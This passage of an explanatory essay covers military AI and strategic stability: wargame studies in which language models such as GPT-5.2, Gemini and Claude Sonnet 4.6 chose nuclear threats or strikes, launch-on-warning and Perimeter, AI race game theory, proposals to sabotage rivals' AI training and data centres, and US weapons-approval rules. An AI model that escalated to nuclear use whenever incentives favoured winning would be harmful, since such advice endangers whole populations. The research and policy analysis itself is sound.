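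Three games ended in full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the accident rule turned it into total war. A rebuttal on the web forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes Payne for passing over the accidents in places, and objects that both games ended before anyone could react to the news of an accident. Payne does explain the two accidents in his main text, but he still writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. The objection weakens claims about total war, but not the finding that the models readily used tactical weapons.

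The way Payne's game awarded territory is a better reason to doubt that finding. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns. Both sides lost military forces in nuclear fighting, but a model that played to win still had good reason to escalate further than its opponent. The absence of concessions is therefore weaker evidence of how the same models would advise a government that stood to lose its cities.

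Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single recommendation, without a contest. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

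The models' answers were often unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because nuclear doctrines differ. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the rate of nuclear choices rose by about 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

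The language a model reasons in can also affect its decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. In a version where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none of the 30 in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

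All three 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2, so its results show how much the design of a test matters.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis of up to 40 turns | In 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | In under 2% of its answers |
| Touchent | Choose the last move when a launch guarantees victory | In 93–100% of runs, depending on the version |

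The three rates are not strictly comparable, partly because a single game in Payne's study contains many decisions. Even so, the model went from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them as the task and the incentives changed. None of the three rates can be used to estimate what it would recommend in a real command centre.

A real command system would differ from all of these tests. It would combine a model with its own instructions, documents and tools, and officers would have other sources of information. Officers could also consult allies, send a private message to the opponent or wait for another satellite pass. Jensen and colleagues did not offer these options. Their study also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more warlike than experts. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models decide on nuclear use.

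The tests do show that a model's answer can change when a question is repeated, reworded or accompanied by a deadline. This weakness would matter in decision support, because a staff officer who asks only once may not know that the answer could have been different. Asking several times would expose some of this disagreement, but consistent advice can still be bad. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases.

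### How a faster war could change launch rules

AI in conventional forces could put pressure on nuclear decisions even if a state kept it out of its nuclear forces. Militaries want software that finds targets and coordinates attacks faster than an opponent can respond. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, called this operating at "machine speed". According to Horowitz, this speed may make an opposing government fear that it will lose a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or that an attack will kill its leaders before they can decide.

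One response is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Under this policy, an error like Oko's could lead directly to war, because nobody waits for an explosion to confirm the warning. Another response is to delegate authority in advance, so that military commanders may launch under set conditions, such as the loss of contact with the capital. Killing the leader is then less likely to prevent retaliation. But delegation gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and a commander who hears nothing from the capital may not know whether an enemy has destroyed it or communications have failed.

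The Soviet Union took the second idea further with Perimeter, a Cold War system that did not use machine learning either. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, the system would detect a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States. The American system also transmitted launch orders automatically, but a person had to activate it first.

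Perimeter might have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who believes that retaliation will follow even after her death can wait when a warning looks doubtful. But the system itself must then correctly determine whether the country is under attack. If those accounts are right, a false detection combined with a broken link to the General Staff could have passed launch authority to local commanders. A modern version might use machine learning to recognise an attack, which would bring all the problems of simulated training data, and the same cyberattack could both corrupt its sensors and cut its communications.

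Other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, also leave less time to decide. Horowitz thinks AI is different because it combines greater speed with the temptation to hand the judgement to an algorithm. He also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement (System 1) and slower, deliberate reasoning (System 2). A leader with only five minutes to decide is more likely to rely on System 1.

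But a fast conventional defeat need not make a state change its nuclear posture. Horowitz notes that plans for nuclear use often already assume that the conventional war has gone badly and that time is short. A state that expects its submarines to survive could still retaliate a week after losing its air force in a single day. This argument is weaker when conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because a conventional attack on those networks could also impair the nuclear forces.

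Cyber operations could make this problem worse. Suppose one state's software breaks into a network that its rival uses to direct aircraft, and the rival's defensive software responds within seconds by isolating parts of the network and attacking the source. If the same network carries data from early-warning radars, officers may stop receiving data from some of them before anyone on either side knows about the cyber exchange. They would then have to decide whether the loss was a side effect of that exchange or the start of a nuclear attack. The likelihood of this kind of inadvertent escalation depends on how far states have separated the networks, which they seldom reveal. Slowing automatic responses, or allowing software to defend a network but not strike back, would reduce the danger but weaken the defence somewhat.

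### Why AI might make a mistaken launch less likely

The same technology could give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need eight minutes to detect and assess its launch, software that does this work in three gives the leader five more minutes to decide. Horowitz argues that faster recognition could leave more time for deliberate reasoning and reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. The extra time helps only if the software's assessment is as reliable as the officers' and the leader uses the time to check it. In some tasks, algorithms may also make fewer mistakes than people, who err when they are tired, angry or poorly trained.

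Horowitz also doubts that militaries would adopt dangerous systems as readily as some warnings assume. Militaries want their systems to work, and they want control over weapons of mass destruction. Leaders generally try to avoid committing themselves to escalation in advance. Modern armed forces test new equipment strictly, and in the American military the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems has been a major obstacle to adopting it.

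Militaries want secure computers but still use networks with known vulnerabilities. Horowitz argues that they have more reason to reject a badly trained algorithm, because it can fail without any attack, while a vulnerable network may work well until somebody hacks it. The distinction is sound, but it assumes that tests will reveal the failure before the system is used. The Patriot was a deployed system with trained crews, and its identification errors still led to deaths. Early warning is harder to test because militaries can only rehearse with simulated attacks. Their desire for reliable systems is therefore more likely to keep out software that fails in ordinary use than software that fails only in a nuclear crisis.

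### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz tries to reconcile the alarming and reassuring cases with a cycle in which people first trust a technology too much, then distrust it, and finally judge it soundly. His model compares how effective people think the technology is with how effective it really is. Many projects collapse in the first stage, when expectations are too high, and this does little harm. But if a military fields an early-warning program at that stage, the program still makes many mistakes and its users are least inclined to look for them.

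Accidents and disappointments then produce what Horowitz calls a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. In a survey nearly a decade ago, soldiers who call in air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. In nuclear warning, people with too little trust in software could ignore it when it would have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz allows that a little distrust may be useful here as a hedge against automation bias.

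In the last stage, which he calls calibration, experience brings expectations into line with performance. Operators know when to rely on the system and when to check it, so they are less likely to trust it too much or too little. Horowitz points out that not every technology follows this sequence. DVD players, for example, improved steadily without a period of exaggerated hopes. An early accident can also turn an organisation against a technology altogether, and people within one military may be at different stages.

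Horowitz sees the greatest risk if AI improves at a moderate pace, because militaries may then be enthusiastic enough to deploy warning software that still has serious reliability problems. If progress is very fast, the software may become reliable before many militaries depend on it, and if it is very slow, they may never think the software ready. For AI that finds hidden missiles and submarines, however, he considers slower progress safer.

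Horowitz's main remedy is to teach everyone who uses these systems, from warning officers to senior policymakers, what algorithms can and cannot do. His experiment with Kahn supports this, since people who knew more about AI were less prone to automation bias. But general knowledge may not be enough, because people also need feedback to learn when to distrust a system, as drivers do when a navigation program takes them to the wrong place. Warning officers can learn from false alarms how often the software raises an alarm without cause, though only in the conditions they have experienced. They will probably never see a nuclear attack, so they cannot learn how often the software would miss one. Each update may also change the software's errors, so officers would have to learn again when to doubt it.

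## Why states race, and when racing can be restrained

Thorough testing, trained officers and slower launch rules would make AI less dangerous in a crisis, but a government that fears being overtaken may decide it has no time for them. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the problem behind this fear, known as the security dilemma. A state that protects itself can make other states less secure even if it plans no attack, and their response may leave the first state no safer than before.

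### Why software makes the security dilemma worse

Suppose a government buys software that merges radar and satellite data so that its air defences can react sooner. The same software could help it attack a neighbour's missile launchers. The neighbour cannot tell which use the government intends, so it prepares for an attack and buys similar software. The government may then see this as a sign of hostility, although its own purchase prompted it.

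Rivals could count missiles to settle such suspicions, but they cannot do the same with AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers published by the American research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps explains that progress in AI depends on datasets, proprietary code and private computer clusters, which outsiders can hardly assess. Companies also do much of the leading work, on timetables that may not suit their governments. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, doubts that outward signs alone could show whether a computer cluster serves civilian or military purposes.

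Each side has a reason to shorten its tests if it fears that a rival may field a similar system first. Brundage finds that AI companies are already shortening theirs. They sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but notes that companies still release models with faults they knew about or could easily have found, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

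This evidence comes from companies with products to sell. Armed forces may be more careful, and the American military has already adopted AI more slowly because it is hard to validate. But governments can loosen their own testing rules when they think they are behind, and Brundage expects them to get most of their advanced AI from the same companies.

Kreps thinks that a long period of uncertainty would be more dangerous than a fast race. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that governments would have less to guess about if AI advanced quickly and openly. This assumes that rivals can see things like test results and the scale of each other's computing. She concedes that a state may lose out if it opens up while its rival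 stays secretive. Racing strengthens that motive for secrecy, so speed alone is unlikely to produce the openness she assumes.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

In an arms race, rivals build up their forces in response to each other. One objection to using the term for AI is that most uses of AI are not weapons. TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* compares AI with electricity and semiconductors, which changed military power but also raised productivity and advanced science. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that countries are competing over net benefits (the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption). A country that developed the most advanced system first could still do worse than a more careful rival. The RAND papers' editors also doubt that there is a single race, citing Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre,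 who count five between the United States and China alone.

Calling the competition a race may also affect behaviour. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to a belief that the first state to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AGI roughly means AI that performs a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. A government that talks about a race with a finish line encourages this belief in its rival.

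But TRENDS also compares AI with the atomic bomb, and the American and Chinese military programmes show why many people call the competition an arms race. Qi (2026), of Peking University, describes these programmes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*. The United States is speeding up military uses of AI to keep its advantage on future battlefields. China wants to make its armed forces more "intelligentized" as part of a plan to modernise them by 2035 and make them world-class by mid-century. Both countries have built AI into weapons and support systems, where it processes intelligence faster and shortens the time between finding a target and firing at it. Both are also exploring software that merges intelligence from many sources and helps commanders direct large operations.

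China says that it does not seek an AI arms race, and Qi writes that senior American officers have also tried to signal restraint. But he observes that each side often treats the other's deployments as pressure and devotes equal or greater resources to catching up. He fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He considers their situation worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both also want to use AI to change the military balance in their favour.

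Qi gives no figures for spending or deployments, so his account is better evidence of what the two governments want than of how much each is reacting to the other. A useful test for an arms race is whether one side would buy less if the other did. Each side probably would buy less software for finding missile launchers and fewer decoys to fool it, but probably not less software for ordering spare parts. The term "arms race" therefore fits particular military uses of AI better than the technology as a whole.

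### A game of restraint

A simple game with two states shows when such a competition can stop. Each state chooses to race to field a military AI system or to show restraint, for instance by finishing its tests first. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The invented numbers below show how much a state values each outcome, and they are the same for both states.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
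|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, which each values at 4, to mutual racing, which each values at 2. The result depends on whether each state values racing alone more or less than mutual restraint.

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3 to a state, perhaps because an untested system brings only a small advantage. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will show restraint.

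- Restraint pays 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average.
- Racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average.

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p*, the probability that the rival restrains, is at least 2/3. A state that thinks its rival equally likely to race or restrain will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither did. If an announcement or a visible pause raised its estimate of *p* to 70 per cent, it would restrain. Reassurance can work because neither state wants to race against a restrained rival. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

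Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 points, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p* on average, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint whatever the value of *p*. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gains a point by racing, so promises and friendly gestures cannot help.

Detection can change the result. Let *q* be the chance that a restrained rival discovers the cheating and starts racing too, which cuts the cheating state's payoff from 5 to 2. The expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q*, which is no better than the 4 from mutual restraint once *q* reaches 1/3.

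When the chance of detection is exactly 1/3, however, a state must still be certain that its rival will show restraint, because it might fail to catch a racer. Suppose both states have the same chance *q* of detecting cheating, and a restrained state that catches its rival also switches to racing and gets 2. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint yields an expected 4*p* + 2*q*(1 − *p*), while racing yields *p*(5 − 3*q*) + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good when *p* ≥ 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). With a 50 per cent chance of detection, *p* must be at least about 67 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance, about 22 per cent is enough. Better detection therefore reduces the trust that restraint requires, though hidden military software is hard to detect.

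The model leaves out false alarms. If a restrained state faces a 10 per cent chance that its rival will wrongly accuse it and set off mutual racing, the expected value of restraint is only 3.8, and the chance of catching a real cheat must rise from 33 to 40 per cent to deter cheating. The model also assumes that detection comes in time. If a state caught cheating kept enough of its lead to gain 4, it would be no worse off than if it had shown restraint, even if detection were certain.

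States choose repeatedly, so they can restrain themselves in small steps and stop if the other side does not follow. This makes cooperation easier than in a game played once. Such a game also leaves out factors that make cooperation harder. Two restrained states may worry about a third that races, and a state that is behind may value restraint differently from one that is ahead. Companies and armed services may also pursue aims of their own.

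### Fear of accidents and the size of the prize

People who expect shared fear to restrain both sides are in effect assuming that the payoff from racing alone is less than 4. Brundage argues that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, just as each generally prefers that the other's nuclear weapons be well secured. He thinks governments do not yet see this interest clearly.

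Fear of an accident could change the game. Suppose that racing by one or both states brings a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that takes 20 points from each. This lowers the average payoff of every outcome except mutual restraint by 2 points. Racing alone falls from 5 to 3, mutual racing from 2 to 0, and restraint against a racer from 0 to −2. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which a state has reason to restrain itself only if it thinks its rival will do the same with probability at least 2/3. Reassurance therefore becomes useful, but it is still needed. Qi, who does not use a model, similarly doubts that recognising common risks is enough to stop a spiral driven by suspicion.

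Others think the prize is too large for such restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could invent new weapons so quickly that it would dominate every rival and might even escape nuclear retaliation. If the payoff from racing alone were 20 instead of 5, the chance of detection would have to reach 89 per cent for restraint to be worthwhile.

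James Fearon, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, thinks the prize is much smaller. He argues that no AI could give a leader high confidence in a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, since the attacker could not rehearse it and the defender could adapt. In his view, even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, though it might seize less important territory. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise sees much hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

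Fearon's case against a disarming strike is convincing for today's AI, because finding every submarine is so hard. But states act on what they expect to gain, and their expectations may be wrong. If only one government believed that racing alone was worth 5, it would race, and the other would have to race too, because racing would get it 2 and holding back would get it 0. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He also expects AI to advance in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. Reassurance would be more likely to work if both governments came to share that view.

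Whether racing can be restrained also depends on the application. Deploying a planning program six months early may bring little benefit, so fear of a serious failure could be enough to make both sides finish their tests. Software that might locate a rival's entire nuclear force would be far more tempting to rush, and restraint would then depend mainly on whether each side could detect that the other was racing.

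### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state could also discourage cheating by making the consequences of being caught worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes threats of sabotage. It calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear relationship in which both sides have a second-strike capability.

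Hendrycks and Schmidt argue that a rival's superintelligence could threaten a state in two ways. If the rival kept control of it, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger. States would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly corrupting a model's training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected this response would have less reason to bid for dominance. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted that such deterrence would become the normal state of affairs.

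*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default and lists precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Neither target had nuclear weapons to respond with, so these cases are weak evidence of what the United States and China would dare to do to each other.

The paper also proposes that governments make this deterrence more stable by discussing which projects they could not tolerate, agreeing on steps of escalation, placing data centres away from cities and letting each other check what the centres are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should avoid protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

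#### Knowing when to strike

The threat works only if states know what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers approach this point gradually. They could hand over a little more research to AI each month without giving a rival a clear reason to act, and once AI did all of it, the rival might have too little time left to respond. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this gradual approach with a nuclear attack, which a state can recognise at once.

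Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has brought down the power grid. But a rival would gain little from causing a blackout in peacetime, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say it could gain total power from superintelligence. A vague threat may therefore fail to stop a rival from seeking dominance through superintelligence, even if it deters attacks on the grid.

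In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two errors the United States could make in judging China's AI progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might watch chips and data centres closely and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had built at much lower cost than leading American ones. Each side might also strike early because it feared the other was about to.

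Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this uncertainty comes from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They also cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right about the source of the uncertainty, but a government with sabotage plans ready can attack on the basis of a mistaken estimate more quickly than one without them.

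#### Whether sabotage would work

In the game with a prize of 20, sabotage that left a caught cheat with nothing would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating only from 89 to 80 per cent. Critics doubt that sabotage would be even that effective. MIRI points out that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

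Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal by arguing that AI projects are vulnerable. They say that the largest data centres give off too much heat to fit easily underground, most companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but would fall behind while doing so. This is a good argument that sabotage could delay a project. Delay would be enough if it let the rival catch up, but would matter less if both sides sabotaged each other and kept racing.

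*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique from RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja quote it as arguing that a state has little reason to stop its AI programme, because it would lose about as much by stopping as it would if the programme were sabotaged. They reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state might choose safer methods and would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

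A state might also be too afraid of retaliation to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that their scheme does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. That answers the objection that victims may be unable to identify a saboteur, but the saboteur may still fear being identified, and no state could expect to hide a missile strike on a data centre.

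#### Vulnerable or protected data centres

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. This is why supporters of this kind of deterrence want AI projects to stay somewhat vulnerable.

Mazarr would instead hide, disperse and protect data centres so that no one could expect an attack on them to succeed. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could win by striking first, while the malfunction proposal relies on both sides being ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues feared that the proposal would lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also recommends mutual promises not to attack AI programmes, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He admits that the two countries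 trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Frelinger and Mueller likewise favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

Protecting data centres would remove a target for a first strike, but it would also make a secret bid for dominance harder to stop. Whether to protect them depends partly on how much power AI could give one state. If Fearon and Mazarr are right that no AI would soon give one state total power, attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is more dangerous than the project the attack would stop. MIRI takes that possibility more seriously and would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could observe these more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

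In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the proposal's logic is to work, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, and he acknowledges that they are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. Even if the two countries reached such a balance, he thinks its survival would depend on whether each could verify that the other was not secretly building superintelligence.

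## How the United States approves and oversees military AI

A government can promise restraint to a rival only if it controls what its own armed forces build. A national oversight body has four tasks that matter for strategic stability. It must find out what the armed services and their suppliers are building, because it cannot restrain a program it does not know about. It must test each system in conditions close to a real crisis, since a drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship could start a fight that neither government wanted. It must be able to reject a system, because otherwise its test results are only advisory. It must also report failures, so that other units stop relying on a faulty system and legislators can judge whether the testing works.

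Several offices of the US Department of Defense share the work of approving and overseeing military AI. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its main rules for weapons are in Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the directive in November 2012. The latest published version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023).

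### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that circles over an area for hours and attacks any missile launcher of a certain model it finds. The drone would be autonomous, even if an operator could call off the attack, because under the directive a type of target is not a specific group. It would be semi-autonomous if the operator picked out one truck on a screen and the drone then steered itself to that truck.

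Autonomous weapons need the approval of senior officials unless they fall under an exemption. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons that are not meant to operate autonomously in any mode;
- supervised weapons that protect bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, by firing at incoming objects during sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels by firing at objects;
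- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a destroyer therefore needs no senior review. The launcher-hunting drone does, and it needs approval twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must approve** | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
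| **Human judgement** | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| **Law** | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the legal review |

Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. The Air Force could therefore try the drone in an exercise without the second approval, but it would need that approval to use even a prototype in combat. On paper, the reviewers can block the weapon's development or fielding by refusing approval.

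In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials named in the table may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver does not cover the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, because those are in other parts of the directive.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

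All these weapons must let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The same is true of the 2023 version, though many people take the requirement for human judgment to mean that a person must approve each attack.

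For the drone, most of the human judgement could come before launch. A commander who has learned how the drone behaves would choose the area, the hours and the type of target. The drone would have to finish its attacks within those limits or, if it could not, stop or get new instructions from an operator. Its controls would have to show what it was doing and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions off.

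The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. That flexibility makes sense for a ship's crew facing 20 missiles, who cannot discuss each one, but it also means that two sets of reviewers could approve very different amounts of human involvement and both comply. The directive is more definite about failure, requiring officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". They do not have to eliminate the risk by never firing.

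The directive's scope is a bigger limitation for strategic stability. It does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes software that tracks Chinese missile trucks by satellite, a language model that summarises reports for a commander and a program that interprets early-warning data, although these could unsettle a nuclear rival more than many armed drones. Separate American laws and policies govern nuclear decisions, and more general rules on responsible AI apply to the rest.

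### Lawyers, testers and the AI office

Lawyers must check every new autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review, against domestic and international law, above all the law of war. A lawful weapon can still be destabilising. Missile launchers are military targets, for example, but the more accurately a drone can strike them, the more a rival with mobile missiles has to fear.

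Two offices oversee most of the testing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental tests, which look for faults while engineers can still change the design. The director of operational test and evaluation assesses how a weapon performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The largest programmes also need the director's approval for their test plans. The chief digital and artificial intelligence officer issues guidance on testing AI, monitors the AI in these weapons and advises the secretary of defense. This officer has a representative in the working group that supports the senior reviewers, but has no vote on approval.

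Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the drone attacks the wrong vehicle on fewer than one mission in 100, testers would need about 300 missions without this error. For one mission in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. Simulations can run that many missions cheaply, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated missions resemble real ones.

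KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described an October survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Defense Department's more than 300 AI projects. The ten projects included tools that identify targets and help with tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

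Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were still at an early stage. Staffing is a clearer weakness. The division that teaches the department about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the others. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify the responsibilities of the office in charge.

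### Rules under revision

In January 2026 the department adopted a new AI strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, suppliers would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

Donald Trump went further on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. It also replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security, which Trump blamed for slowing adoption. The new memorandum still requires testing and holds commanders accountable. It covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt, so it applies to the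 planning and warning software that the directive leaves out, though in much less detail. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods for White House review.

The deadline for the new directive was 3 September 2026. The department does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though officials could have finished a revision without announcing it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision. Annual reviews could keep it up to date with the technology, but each one also gives officials an opportunity to loosen it.

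Congress has mostly asked for information. Under section 251 of the defence authorisation act for 2024, the department must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Section 1066 of the act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision gives legislators a veto over a particular weapon. In 2026 a Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, and a separate Senate bill would deal with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

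### The dispute with Anthropic

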